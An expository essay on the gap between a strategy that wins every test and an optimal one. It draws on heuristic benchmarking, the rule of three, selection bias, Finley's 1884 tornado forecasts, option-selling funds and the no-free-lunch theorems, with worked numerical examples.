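# Strategies that win every test without being optimal: the limits of empirical dominance

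## What is the difference between an unbeaten strategy and an optimal one?

An unbeaten method has led every comparison so far, whereas an optimal method is one that no other method could improve on, including methods that nobody has written down yet. People often choose a method for a recurring task, such as packing containers or forecasting demand, by running several candidates on the same collection of problems and keeping the one with the best score. Occasionally one candidate leads every such comparison for years, and its users tend to call it optimal, which is a much stronger claim than the comparisons can support. Researchers in operations research, computer science, game theory and the psychology of judgement have all had to work out how far a record of wins supports that claim, often using different names for the same few ideas.

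### What a test consists of

An instance is one concrete problem on which someone runs a strategy, such as one list of items to pack or one match against one opponent. Rardin and Uzsoy (2001), in *Experimental Evaluation of Heuristic Optimization Algorithms*, use "problem" for the general form, like the travelling salesman problem (find the shortest round trip through a set of cities), and "instance" for a particular numerical case of it. They picture an experiment as a grid with a row for each instance, a column for each procedure under test and one run in each cell.

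The rows of the grid come from a test distribution, which is the source of the test instances and the frequency of each kind. The columns hold the pool, the set of rival strategies that a strategy has actually competed against. Each cell contains the value of a performance measure, a rule that turns a run into a number. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, writes this number as Perf(A, z), the performance of algorithm A on input z. It may be a running time, or the length of a tour divided by the length of the shortest possible tour. The expected result of strategy s is its average over the distribution, which is the sum of p(i) × m(i, s) over all instances, where p(i) is the probability of instance i and m(i, s) is the result of s on it.

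Most of the strategies in such grids are heuristics. A heuristic is a rule that produces an answer or an action without a guarantee that it is the best one. Barr, Golden and colleagues (1995), in *Designing and Reporting on Computational Experiments with Heuristic Methods*, emphasize speed and define a heuristic as a set of steps for quickly finding a high-quality solution. A heuristic may find the best answer on many instances, but its user has no proof that it did. Learned policies, which are rules for choosing actions produced by training rather than written by hand, usually come without a guarantee too. The programs that beat the strongest human players at the board game Go contain such policies.

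Suppose a firm packs three kinds of orders, and all orders of the same kind cost the same to pack. The firm has tried two heuristics, H1 and H2. A third, H3, would also work, but nobody has thought of it.

| Kind of order | Share of the test | H1 | H2 | H3 (untried) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| B | 5% | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| C | 0% | 40 | 12 | 11 |
| Mean cost on the test | | 10.1 | 11.1 | 9.15 |

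H1 has a mean cost of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 12 = 10.1 and is cheaper than H2 on every test order. It therefore has empirical dominance, meaning that it consistently beats every rival in its pool on instances from the test distribution. H2 will never beat it on an order from that distribution, however many the firm draws. But H1 is not optimal, because H3, which was not in the pool, would have done the same work at a mean cost of 9.15.

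### Five claims about one record

H1's record invites five statements, of which only the first two are true.

1. H1 has not lost in the tests run.
2. H1 has the best expected result in its pool.
3. H1 is optimal for the test distribution.
4. H1 strictly dominates its rivals.
5. H1 has the best worst case.

Checking that H1 has not lost requires only the score sheet and an agreed meaning of "lose". The meaning has to be agreed because a strategy can finish a tournament with the most points without outscoring its opponents in individual matches. Tit for tat did this in two tournaments of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate.

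A strategy's expected result is an average over the whole distribution, including instances that nobody drew. Showing that it is the best in the pool requires a large enough sample from that distribution, with every rival run on the same instances. Rardin and Uzsoy add that procedures of very different speed should get the same computing time. A strategy can also win most instances and still have a worse average. In a different mixture, 95% A and 5% C, H1 wins nineteen orders in twenty, but its expected cost is 11.5 against H2's 11.05, because the extra cost of one order at 40 outweighs the savings of 1 on each of the other nineteen. A trial of twenty orders from that mixture has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of containing no C, in which case H1 would win every order despite its higher expected cost.

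A strategy is optimal for a distribution if it has the best expected result on that distribution among all possible strategies, tried or untried. More testing within the pool cannot establish this, because the claim also covers strategies outside it. Establishing it requires knowing how good a result could be. The usual measure is the optimality gap, the difference between a strategy's result and the best possible result on the same instance. If H3's costs are the lowest possible, H1's gap is 1 on A, 0 on B and 29 on C, and averages 0.95 on the test. The firm cannot get any of these figures from its own records.

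Rardin and Uzsoy think there is no satisfactory way to estimate the best possible result when computing it exactly would take too long, though some ways are better than others. Researchers can solve small instances exactly and hope that the gap they find between the heuristic and the optimum carries over to large ones. Rardin and Uzsoy like this approach least, because small instances have few feasible solutions and heuristics behave erratically on them. A proven bound is better evidence. If somebody has proved that no rule can average below 10 on the test, a heuristic that averages 10.1 is within 0.1 of the optimum, but if the proven bound is only 5, the same heuristic may be excellent or poor. For some classic problems, researchers can also generate instances around a solution that is optimal by construction.

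When none of these methods works, researchers compare a heuristic with the best solution anyone has found. Rardin and Uzsoy consider this a fair substitute for the optimum when many people have worked on the same instance, but distrust it when the best solution comes from a few runs of similar methods. In their own example, scheduling jobs on one machine, they had no satisfactory bound and relied mainly on the best schedule that any of their procedures had found. An error of 0.0% by this measure means that a heuristic matched the best solution found, which may still be far from optimal. H1, for example, would show zero error on every order in the firm's test.

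One strategy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well on every possible instance and better on at least one. Decision theorists usually call this weak dominance, and the principle of admissibility, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, is that one ought not to choose a weakly dominated option. Showing strict dominance normally takes a proof, or a complete enumeration if the instances are few, because the evidence has to cover every possible instance. A single counterexample refutes the claim. Orders of kind C keep H1 from strictly dominating H2, even though the firm has never seen one.

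H3 strictly dominates both H1 and H2, so no mixture of A, B and C can put either of them ahead of it. But H3 need not be optimal, since a fourth rule might pack A for 8. Strict dominance is rare between serious competitors. Roughgarden observes that for almost any two algorithms, each does better than the other on some inputs. He gives the example of sorting a list of n items. InsertionSort's running time grows in proportion to n if the list is already in order but to n² in general, while MergeSort's grows as n log n either way.

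Finally, the worst case is 40 for H1, 13 for H2 and 12 for H3. H2 lost every test, but it has the better worst case of the two rules the firm has tried. When instances differ greatly in size, the worst-case ratio is more useful. It is the largest value, over all instances, of a strategy's cost divided by the lowest possible cost. If we again treat H3 as the best possible, H1's ratio is 40/11, about 3.6, and H2's is 11/9, about 1.2. Showing that the ratio never exceeds some value requires a proof that covers all instances. A single instance can show that the ratio is at least as bad as some value, so researchers search for or build adversarial instances, which are meant to make a particular strategy do badly.

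A good worst case does not show that an algorithm performs well on average or is the best on every instance. Binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it, needs at most about log₂ N probes for a list of N entries, or about twenty for a million. *Optimal Aggregation Algorithms for Middleware* classes it as optimal in the worst case but not on every instance, because a procedure that happens to look in the right place first needs only one probe. In linear programming, where the task is to optimise a linear quantity under linear constraints, ranking algorithms by their worst case is misleading. Roughgarden recounts that the simplex method takes exponential time on inputs designed to make it slow, while the ellipsoid method has a far better worst-case guarantee but cannot compete with simplex in practice.

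### Three ways to fall short

According to *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020), researchers must choose the performance measures, problem instances and algorithms for every benchmark study. Any of these choices can allow a suboptimal strategy to go unbeaten, and repeating the same test does not correct for them.

The pool may lack a better strategy, as the firm's pool lacks H3. The missing strategy may also just combine rules already in the pool. Suppose the firm can recognise an order of kind C before packing it. It could then use H1 for A and B and H2 for C, at costs of 10, 12 and 12. This combination strictly dominates both H1 and H2, but it would have tied exactly with H1 on the test, so the results gave nobody a reason to look for it. *ASlib* (2015), a benchmark library for research on choosing an algorithm for each instance, cautions that working out an instance's features also takes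 computation, which should be counted when measuring performance. *Testing Heuristics* (Hooker, 1995) describes a further difficulty with real pools, which is that new methods often have to compete with established programs that have been refined for decades, and people may abandon a promising rival before anyone has developed it.

The instances can also change. A distribution shift is a difference between the test distribution and the instances met in use. Let q be the share of C among the orders the firm receives after the test. On the other orders, a share of 1 − q, H1 costs 1 less than H2, whatever the split between A and B. On C it costs 28 more. The two rules break even when 1 − q = 28q, or q = 1/29, about 3.4%, so H1 is the better choice at 3% and H2 is at 4%. The threshold is so low because the loss on a C order is 28 times the gain on any other. The firm's test gave C no weight,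 so it could not reveal the size of that loss.

Hooker gives a reason to expect such blind spots in published test sets. Problems usually enter the literature in papers that report a new algorithm's success on them, so the sets favour problems that existing algorithms handle well. Once a set is standard, algorithms with other strengths look poor on it and tend to go unpublished. He doubts that researchers would recognise a representative set if they had one.

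The measure may also leave out something that matters. Barr and colleagues count speed, accuracy, robustness and simplicity among the merits of a heuristic, and packing cost records at most one or two of these. If each run of H1 used computing time worth 2 units and H2 ran for nothing, the full mean costs would be 12.1 for H1 and 11.1 for H2. H1 would still have won every test on packing cost, but the firm would have no reason to care about that figure in isolation. How a gap is reported matters too. Rardin and Uzsoy warn that adding a constant to every cost shrinks a percentage error without changing any ranking. H1's mean is 10.4% above H3's, but if the accounts add a fixed charge of 100 to each order, the excess drops to 0.9%.

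### Best choice without best answers

A firm that settles for a heuristic has not necessarily made a mistake. Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" for behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity a decision maker actually has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. Under the strict theory of rational choice, someone who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit, which is wasteful if the computation costs more than the prize.

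In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian distinguish perfect rationality from bounded optimality. A perfectly rational agent has the best expected value among all possible mappings from observations to actions. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program with the best expected value among those its machine can execute. In tournament chess, no program on a standard personal computer can be perfectly rational, because the clock runs while it calculates. But only a finite number of programs fit into a given memory, so at least one of them has the best expected score, even if nobody knows which one.

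They can identify the optimal program in a simpler setting, where each decision rule has a known running time and a known quality, meaning the expected reward of the action it recommends. They prove that with a fixed deadline, the best program is the single rule of highest quality that finishes in time. In one of their examples, three rules have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. Under a six-second deadline the middle rule is optimal, although the slowest gives better answers. If the deadline instead falls at random between 0 and 10 seconds, the slowest rule finishes in three cases out of ten and has an expected reward of 0.21 on its own, against 0.25 for the middle rule. Whether a strategy is optimal therefore depends on the set of strategies it is compared with. If the fixed deadline moves from six seconds to seven, the slowest rule also finishes in time,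 and the middle rule is no longer optimal.

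## How much does a record without losses prove?

A strategy that has never lost may still lose sometimes, but a longer record is evidence of a lower loss rate. Twenty straight wins are compatible with a loss rate of more than one in eight. Three hundred make a rate above 1% hard to believe, provided the tests were independent and came from the same source as the instances the strategy will be used on later.

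### The rule of three

Suppose that a strategy loses any given test with probability p, and that the result of one test has no bearing on the next. It then wins a single test with probability 1 − p and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians exclude a value of p at the 95% level if a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance under it. The values that remain satisfy

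(1 − p)^n ≥ 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≥ ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the condition becomes np ≤ 3, or p ≤ 3/n.

This result is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, but only for samples of more than 30 patients. After 300 wins and no losses, the rule gives an upper limit of 1% on the loss rate, close to the exact limit of 0.99%. It is too pessimistic for small samples. After ten wins it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. The number three corresponds to 95% confidence, and for 99% it becomes 4.6.

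The limit is the top of a range that starts at zero, and the two ends can have very different consequences. *The First Positive* applies the rule to the false-positive rate of a medical test that produced no false positives in 13,000 cases. The upper limit is 3/13,000, or about one in 4,300. The condition was so rare that even at this low rate, only 1.7% of the people who tested positive would have it, compared with all of them at a rate of zero.

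Somebody who has to make a decision may therefore want a best estimate as well as a limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits adopted out of caution can backfire in later calculations. It recommends putting all available knowledge into a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible loss rates before the test. The simplest prior treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It leads to the rule of succession, which adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to the record. *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) suggests this rule for small samples of forecasts. After 300 wins and no losses, the rule gives an expected loss rate of 1/302, or 0.33%. Another common prior adds half a win and half a loss and gives 0.17%. Both priors are supposed to be neutral, yet one estimate is twice the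 other, so a clean record alone does not determine the expected loss rate.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining probabilities obtained from the rule compounds its pessimism. If a process has ten steps, each of which has worked in 300 separate trials, the limit for each step is 1% and the limits add up to about 10%. But if every step failed 1% of the time, the chance of ten clean records would be about 0.05^10, or one in ten trillion.

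The rule can also be far too optimistic if the tests are not independent, because the n in the formula counts only independent tests. Suppose the packing firm's 300 orders came from ten customers, each of whom placed thirty nearly identical orders, so that H1 wins or loses all thirty together. The firm has then run ten independent tests, and the limit is 26% instead of 1%. If each customer's orders are less alike, the effective number of tests is between 10 and 300.

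A change in the source of orders affects p rather than n, because p is the loss rate on the test distribution. The firm's test contained no orders of kind C, the only kind on which H1 loses to H2. Three million wins on that test would lower the upper limit on p to one in a million, but H1 would still lose 10% of the time on a mixture with 10% C. The firm can bound the loss rate on a new source only if it knows something about that source. If it knows that at most 2% of future orders will be of a kind missing from the test, and H1 has 300 independent wins, the loss rate in use should be at most about 3%, even if H1 loses on every unfamiliar order.

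### Picking the winner

The calculation also assumes that somebody chose the strategy before seeing its results. Usually people instead test many candidates and keep the one that did best, and the best result in a large group is partly due to luck.

Suppose twenty heuristics are equally good, and each one's average score differs from its true value by a chance error whose typical size is the standard error. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a single heuristic's error is below x standard errors. If the errors are independent, the probability that all twenty are below x is Φ(x)^20. For normally distributed errors, this probability reaches one half at x = 1.82, and the largest error averages 1.87 standard errors. So the winner will, on average, look about 1.9 standard errors better than it is.

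If packing costs vary from order to order with a standard deviation of 5, and each heuristic packs 100 orders, the standard error is 5/√100 = 0.5. The winner's average cost will be about 0.93 lower than its true cost, which is nearly as large as H1's real advantage of 1 over H2 on the firm's orders. This gap grows slowly with the number of candidates, to 2.5 standard errors for the best of 100 and 3.2 for the best of 1,000. Testing every heuristic on the same orders helps, because a batch of difficult orders then raises all the costs without changing the ranking. Using four times as many orders halves the gap.

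Selection weakens a clean record as evidence. A strategy that loses 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of winning 300 tests in a row, so by the rule of three, 300 straight wins just exclude a 1% loss rate at the 95% level. But if twenty such strategies each take 300 independent tests, the chance that at least one finishes without a loss is 1 − 0.951^20, or 63%. Someone who hears only about that one will think it better than it is. When any of twenty equally good strategies could have produced the record, the loss rate it excludes at the 95% level rises from 1% to about 2%.

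The remedy is to run the winner on new instances that weren't used to choose it. Its expected score on those instances is its true value, however lucky it was before. Machine-learning researchers face a version of this problem when many teams reuse one test set. Rerunning a tournament with new random seeds, such as Robert Axelrod's, which tit for tat won, checks for one source of luck.

### Rules that are right because the exception is rare

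Some rules have excellent records because the cases they would get wrong are rare. The blogger Scott Alexander described several in a 2022 essay, "Heuristics That Almost Always Work", and Zvi Mowshowitz answered him case by case in "Rock is Strong".

One of Alexander's characters is a doctor who tells every patient that it's nothing and that they should take two aspirin. She is right 99.9% of the time, and hardly anybody notices the two or three cancers or similar illnesses she misses over her career. Alexander thinks a rock with her advice written on it could replace her.

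In another case, a queen rules an island whose volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of her volcanologists study faint signs in the lava and occasionally raise the alarm. Others always report that the volcano is not erupting. The queen punishes false alarms and promotes the advisers who never raise one, until only they are left. After five hundred years the volcano erupts, and no adviser has given a warning. A rule that always predicts no eruption has a 61% chance of lasting that long without an error (0.999^500). The island's queens could have learned little from its success because, by the rule of three, five hundred quiet years do not exclude an eruption rate of 0.6% a year, six times the real one.

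Alexander's main complaint is that agreement among experts who only follow the rule provides no information, yet it still makes people more confident. For example, someone who starts out 99.9% sure that nothing will happen becomes 99.999% sure after several such experts all agree.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, supports him. How far an expert's "no" should move a listener depends on how much more likely the expert is to say it when there is no eruption than when there is one. If an adviser always says "no", the probability of no eruption stays at 99.9%, even with a hundred such advisers. Raising it to 99.999% would require advisers who, as a group, miss only about one eruption in a hundred. Ten independent advisers could manage that if each caught 37% of eruptions and raised no false alarms.

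Mowshowitz does not dispute this calculation. He thinks a sensible listener already knows that experts' opinions tend to follow the obvious rule, and so will hardly revise a figure like 99.9%. A listener should reason this way, but it is harder than it sounds. Counting correct reports does not help the queen distinguish an expert who would have noticed the signs from one who never looks, because both have the same record until the exception occurs. Mowshowitz suggests two ways around this. The queen could leave something with a strange smell near the volcano and see who reports it, or become suspicious when too many years pass without any warning. The planted smell would be an adversarial instance for an adviser who always says "no".

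He also denies that the experts are as useless as Alexander claims. A doctor who would order an examination for a patient with an enormous growth on the nose is not following a constant rule, and when she sends someone home she has at least confirmed that nothing obvious is wrong. A security guard who dismisses every noise as the wind may still deter thieves by being visible and satisfy the insurance company. These are good objections to the claim that the expert has no value, but they don't refute the claim about information for any expert who really does ignore the evidence.

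In his best argument, Mowshowitz supposes that the doctor sees two patients an hour for eight hours a day, five days a week, fifty weeks a year, for forty years, or 160,000 patients in all. If she misses three cancers, one of which was untreatable, thorough examinations would have saved one life per 80,000 patients, but would also have caused many false alarms and unnecessary treatments. He is right that she would be correct more than 99.99% of the time; at 99.9%, she would have missed 160 cancers.

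Whether she is a good doctor depends on this difference. Suppose a thorough examination costs an extra $50 and finds every treatable case. If she missed three cancers, two of them treatable, the examinations would cost $8 million over her career, or $4 million per life saved. If she missed 160, with the same share treatable, they would cost about $75,000 per life saved. Alexander's story includes both the 99.9% and the two or three deaths, but they can't both be true of a full career.

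A rule's accuracy also depends on how often somebody counts its results. Lifeguards make a check every 15 to 30 seconds, and a former lifeguard commenting on Mowshowitz's post estimated that someone was drowning on about one check in 100,000. The rule "nobody is drowning" would be right on 99.999% of checks. But at one check every 20 seconds, 100,000 checks take about 70 eight-hour days, so a lifeguard who followed the rule would ignore roughly one drowning swimmer each summer.

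Mowshowitz is on weaker ground when he discusses a pundit who predicts that nothing will ever change. He expects the pundit's Brier score to explode as soon as something does. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It cannot exceed 1 on any question. Only the logarithmic score, minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, has no upper limit. Lower is better on both. Consider 1,000 questions on which one unlikely event occurs:

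| Forecaster | Correct | Total Brier score | Total logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 99.9% | 1.000 | infinite |
| Always 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.999 | 7.9 |
| 20% on five questions, including the event, and 0% on the rest | 99.9% | 0.800 | 2.5 |

In the percentages, any forecast below 50% counts as "no", so the informed forecaster in the last row does no better than the rock. She has the best Brier score of the three, but the other two are almost tied. The logarithmic score clearly separates all three.

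### Finley's tornado forecasts

Meteorologists had this argument in 1884. Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps had spent that spring forecasting, usually twice a day, whether a tornado would occur in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reconstructs his results:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
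| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley counted every correct forecast as a success, whether it predicted a tornado or not. That gave him a success rate of (28 + 2,680)/2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who predicted "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page on forecast evaluation from an Australian weather and climate research centre, reports that some districts reached 100% accuracy over the three months. With about 156 forecasts per district, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.9% on the error rate. Tornadoes occurred in 1.8% of all forecast periods, so a perfect district record was too short to distinguish a forecaster who could predict tornadoes from one who never predicted any in a district of average risk.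 The true limit is probably higher, because the weather is similar from one period to the next.

Gilbert proposed a measure that gives no credit for the easy cases. Finley issued 100 tornado forecasts and there were 51 tornadoes, so if he had placed his forecasts at random, he would have expected 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.82 hits. Gilbert subtracted these lucky hits from the actual ones and divided by the number of occasions on which a tornado was forecast or observed, less the same correction:

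(28 − 1.82)/(28 + 72 + 23 − 1.82) = 0.216.

The philosopher C. S. Peirce suggested a different measure later that year. He took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast and subtracted the share of tornado-free periods in which Finley had forecast one:

28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523.

Peirce imagined mixing an infallible forecaster's forecasts with random ones, and his score is the infallible forecaster's share of the mixture. Both measures are now called skill scores because they compare a forecaster with a standard that requires no skill. Someone who always or never forecasts a tornado scores 0 on both.

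Stephenson adds an instructive variation. Finley forecast nearly twice as many tornadoes as observers reported, and he could have corrected this by withdrawing about half of his tornado forecasts at random, more or less by tossing a coin. He would have been left with about 14 hits, 37 false alarms and 37 misses. Throwing away information in this way raises the percentage of correct forecasts and lowers both skill scores:

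| Forecaster | Correct | Gilbert's score | Peirce's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley | 96.6% | 0.216 | 0.523 |
| Finley with about half his tornado forecasts withdrawn at random | 97.4% | 0.150 | 0.261 |
| "Never a tornado" | 98.2% | 0 | 0 |

The skill scores reverse the ranking and also indicate that Finley's forecasts had some skill. Stephenson confirms this with the odds ratio. The odds that Finley had forecast a tornado were 28 to 23 when one occurred and 72 to 2,680 when none did, so the first odds are about 45 times the second. The logarithm of that ratio is twelve standard errors above zero, the value for forecasts unrelated to the weather. This somewhat overstates the certainty, because the calculation treats forecasts for neighbouring districts as independent, but the margin is large.

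How much Finley knew is less clear. Peirce's score is more than twice Gilbert's, mainly because Gilbert's measure penalises the 72 false alarms heavily, while Peirce's divides them by 2,752 quiet periods. Some of those alarms may have been correct, since Finley warned that tornado reports from his 800 or so stations were incomplete. But Murphy reports that another meteorologist, Curtis, applied Gilbert's measure to the forecasts for June 1885 and got only 0.14. M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician, thought that averaging successes on such different kinds of forecast was worthless, and that correcting the average for chance only made this harder to see.

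### Steady gains and rare losses

An investor can produce a similar record by selling put options. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, so it works like insurance against a fall in the market. The seller collects a premium every time and pays out only when prices fall far enough. In 2001 the economist Andrew Lo described a hypothetical fund, Capital Decimation Partners, that used this strategy. Between crashes, the fund appears to make money with little risk.

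Investors often judge a fund by its Sharpe ratio, the average return in excess of a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. This ratio can be very misleading. Suppose a fund has a 98% chance each month of earning an excess return of either 0.2% or 1.8%, with equal probability, and a 2% chance of losing 60%. In the good months, the average excess return is 1% and the standard deviation is 0.8%, which gives a monthly Sharpe ratio of 1.25, or 4.3 when annualised (multiplied by √12). Over all months, however, the average excess return is 0.98 × 1% − 0.02 × 60% = −0.22%, and the true annualised ratio is about −0.09. Yet the fund has a 48% chance (0.98^36) of completing three years without a 60% loss.

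Selection further weakens the evidence from a record without losses. If a hundred managers run independent funds of this type, about 48 will have three-year records without a loss, and those whose funds crashed may have closed them and dropped out of the comparison.

Economists call a related difficulty the peso problem. In the early 1970s Mexico fixed the peso's exchange rate against the dollar, but peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits. An analyst with data only from those years would have concluded that holding pesos was a free profit. Investors who feared a devaluation had good reason to demand the extra interest, and Mexico devalued the peso in 1976. Suppose that the extra interest was 4% a year and that investors saw a 10% chance each year of losing 40%. The extra interest would then have just offset the expected loss, and ten years of data would still have had a 35%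 chance of containing no devaluation. The analyst would have needed other evidence, such as the history of other fixed exchange rates, because better statistics on the same ten years would not have helped.

### When a rare failure outweighs a long record

Whether a rare failure matters depends on its cost as well as its probability. Suppose that a strategy does better than its alternative by g on each ordinary instance and worse by L on each failure. Its expected advantage per instance is

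(1 − p) × g − p × L.

This is negative whenever p is greater than g/(g + L). For H1 and H2, g is 1 and L is 28, which gives the break-even point of 1/29 from the firm's example. For the simplified fund, g is 1 and L is 60, so the break-even point is 1/61, or 1.6%. The actual probability of a crash was 2%, so the fund was a bad investment even though it succeeded 98% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to a warning, except that the rare event now brings the gain. Tornadoes followed 28 of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts. Acting on all of them would have been worthwhile if the loss avoided by preparing for a real tornado was more than 72/28, or about 2.6, times the loss caused by a false alarm. Tornadoes can kill people, so this condition is not demanding, provided people could do something useful with a warning for an entire district. Stephenson notes that the expected loss from catastrophic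 events generally depends more on the share of events that are forecast than on the rate of false alarms. In an 1890 paper that Murphy summarises, Nichols similarly argued that a probability too low to justify an ordinary weather prediction might justify a tornado warning.

The break-even point and the rule of three together determine how long a clean record must be. To exclude every loss rate at which the strategy would be the worse choice, 3/n must be below g/(g + L), so n must be greater than about 3 × (1 + L/g). By the exact formula, the firm would need 86 straight wins on orders drawn independently from the source it will face in future. An investor would need 182 months without a crash, just over fifteen years, before concluding at the 95% level that the fund was worth holding.

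Someone who needs only a best estimate of the loss rate can use fewer tests. If all loss rates are treated as equally likely beforehand, the expected loss rate after n wins is 1/(n + 2), which falls below 1/29 after 28 wins. Under both standards, the number of tests required grows in proportion to L/g. If one loss cancels the gains from 10,000 wins, the stricter standard requires about 30,000 independent tests without a loss, and the looser one about 10,000.

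## Can any strategy be the best on every problem?

No strategy is the best on every problem if the problems include every possible arrangement of good and bad solutions. Averaged over all these problems, every search method gets the same result, so a method that does better than another on some problems must do worse on others. Real problems cover a much narrower range, on which some methods are better than others, but picking the better one takes some knowledge of the problems. Someone without that knowledge can still guarantee a result close to that of the best method in a given pool.

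### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, study searches in which the only way to learn about a problem is to try solutions. A problem is an unknown function that assigns a value to each possible solution, and the numbers of solutions and values are finite. A search method tries one solution at a time, observes its value, and uses everything it has seen to choose the next. It never tries the same solution twice, and its score depends only on the observed values and their order, not on computing time. They prove that every method has the same average score over all possible functions, under any such scoring rule.

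Three points in a row, each with a value of 0 or 1, are enough to see why. There are eight possible functions, and the aim is to find a point with value 1. The table shows how many probes each of three search orders needs.

| Values at first, middle, last point | First, middle, last | Middle, last, first | Last, first, middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | never | never | never |
| 001 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
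| 010 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 101 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Found on first probe | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Found within two probes | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Letting the second probe depend on what the first one found does not help. Whichever point the searcher probes first, four of the eight functions have a 1 there. If the first probe finds a 0, four functions remain possible, and whichever of the other points is probed next, exactly two of them have a 1 there. The second probe therefore adds two successes, for a total of six. Over the full set of functions, the value at one point carries no information about the value at any other, so no method can use the first result to choose a better second point. Wolpert and Macready point out that, for the same reason, hill climbing (moving to better neighbouring points) is on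 average no better at finding a maximum than hill descending.

One method can win on more functions than another even when their averages are equal. The order first-middle-last needs fewer probes than middle-last-first on two functions and more on three, so it loses the match 2–3. Middle-last-first loses 2–3 to last-first-middle, which loses 2–3 to first-middle-last. The averages are equal because in each match the loser has one win by two probes, and all the other wins are by one. Wolpert and Macready use the term "head-to-head minimax distinction" for this kind of asymmetry, in which one method sometimes beats another by a margin that the other never achieves in return.

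The theorem does not cover methods such as branch and bound, which examine partial solutions to rule out whole groups of complete ones. H3 could also still be at least as good as H1 and H2 on every order the packing firm could receive, because the firm's three kinds of order make up only a small part of all possible functions.

### Which sets of problems make all methods equal?

Suppose the searcher learns that the values never decrease from left to right. Only 000, 001, 011 and 111 remain. Starting at the last point now succeeds at once on three of these four functions, while starting at the first point does so on only one. On the four functions that were ruled out, these counts are reversed. A benchmark of non-decreasing functions would therefore show a large and real lead for starting at the last point, but that lead would not carry over to the other four functions.

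Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 exactly when such a lead is possible. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) restates their result that all search methods perform equally on a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the points of any function in the set produces another function in the set. The set of 001, 010 and 100 is closed, and every method needs two probes on average to find the 1. The set of non-decreasing functions is not closed, because swapping the last two points turns 001 into 010.

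An unclosed set always allows some difference between methods. Suppose one method probes first, middle, last, another probes first, last, middle, and a method earns a point for observing exactly 0, 0, 1 in that order. The first method earns the point on 001, while the second could earn it only on 010, which is not in the set. Igel and Toussaint's general proof uses the same construction. Because the scoring rule is contrived, the theorem does not guarantee an advantage on any measure a user would care about. They describe the advantage as a possible "Free Appetizer" rather than a free lunch.

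Closed sets are rare. With three points and two possible values, 0 and 1, a closed set must contain all the functions with a given number of 1s or none of them, which leaves 15 closed sets out of 255. With ten points the proportion is about one in 10^305. This count is weak evidence about real sets of problems, because nobody draws those at random. Igel and Toussaint give a better argument. In most real problems some solutions are neighbours, like two delivery routes that differ by one swap, and values can change only so much between neighbours. If no function in a set has its highest value next to its lowest, the set cannot be closed, because some shuffle would put the two side by side.

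Igel and Toussaint also extend the theorem to functions with unequal probabilities. All methods then perform equally if and only if any two functions that are rearrangements of each other are equally likely. An uneven distribution is therefore not enough to make one method better than another. For example, if each point independently has a 90% chance of being a 1, functions with many 1s are much more likely than functions with few, but the first probe has the same 90% chance of finding a 1 at every point.

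### Does the theorem matter for real problems?

Nobody in this debate, including Wolpert and Macready, thinks that real problems are spread evenly over all functions. They conclude that when one method is superior, it is always because it fits the problems it meets. A method has a good expected result if it does well on the functions that are likely to occur. On this view, decades of research on the travelling salesman problem have produced algorithms that fit the kinds of tour researchers care about, and simple rules of judgement succeed in some environments for a similar reason. Wolpert and Macready warn against generalising from tests on a few sample problems.

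They add that structure helps only a searcher who knows what it is. Suppose the three values are sorted, but the searcher doesn't know in which direction. Starting at the last point works better on the non-decreasing functions, and starting at the first works better on the non-increasing ones. If both directions are equally likely, every starting point succeeds half the time, so the searcher has no reason to prefer one, despite the structure.

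Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applies the argument to cross-validation, which tests candidate methods on data held back from them and keeps the best. This is similar to the remedy for lucky winners, which is to rerun them on new instances. Wolpert compares it with "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the worst candidate. Each procedure beats the other equally often at predicting cases outside the data, when wins are counted over all possible functions and weighted by their size.

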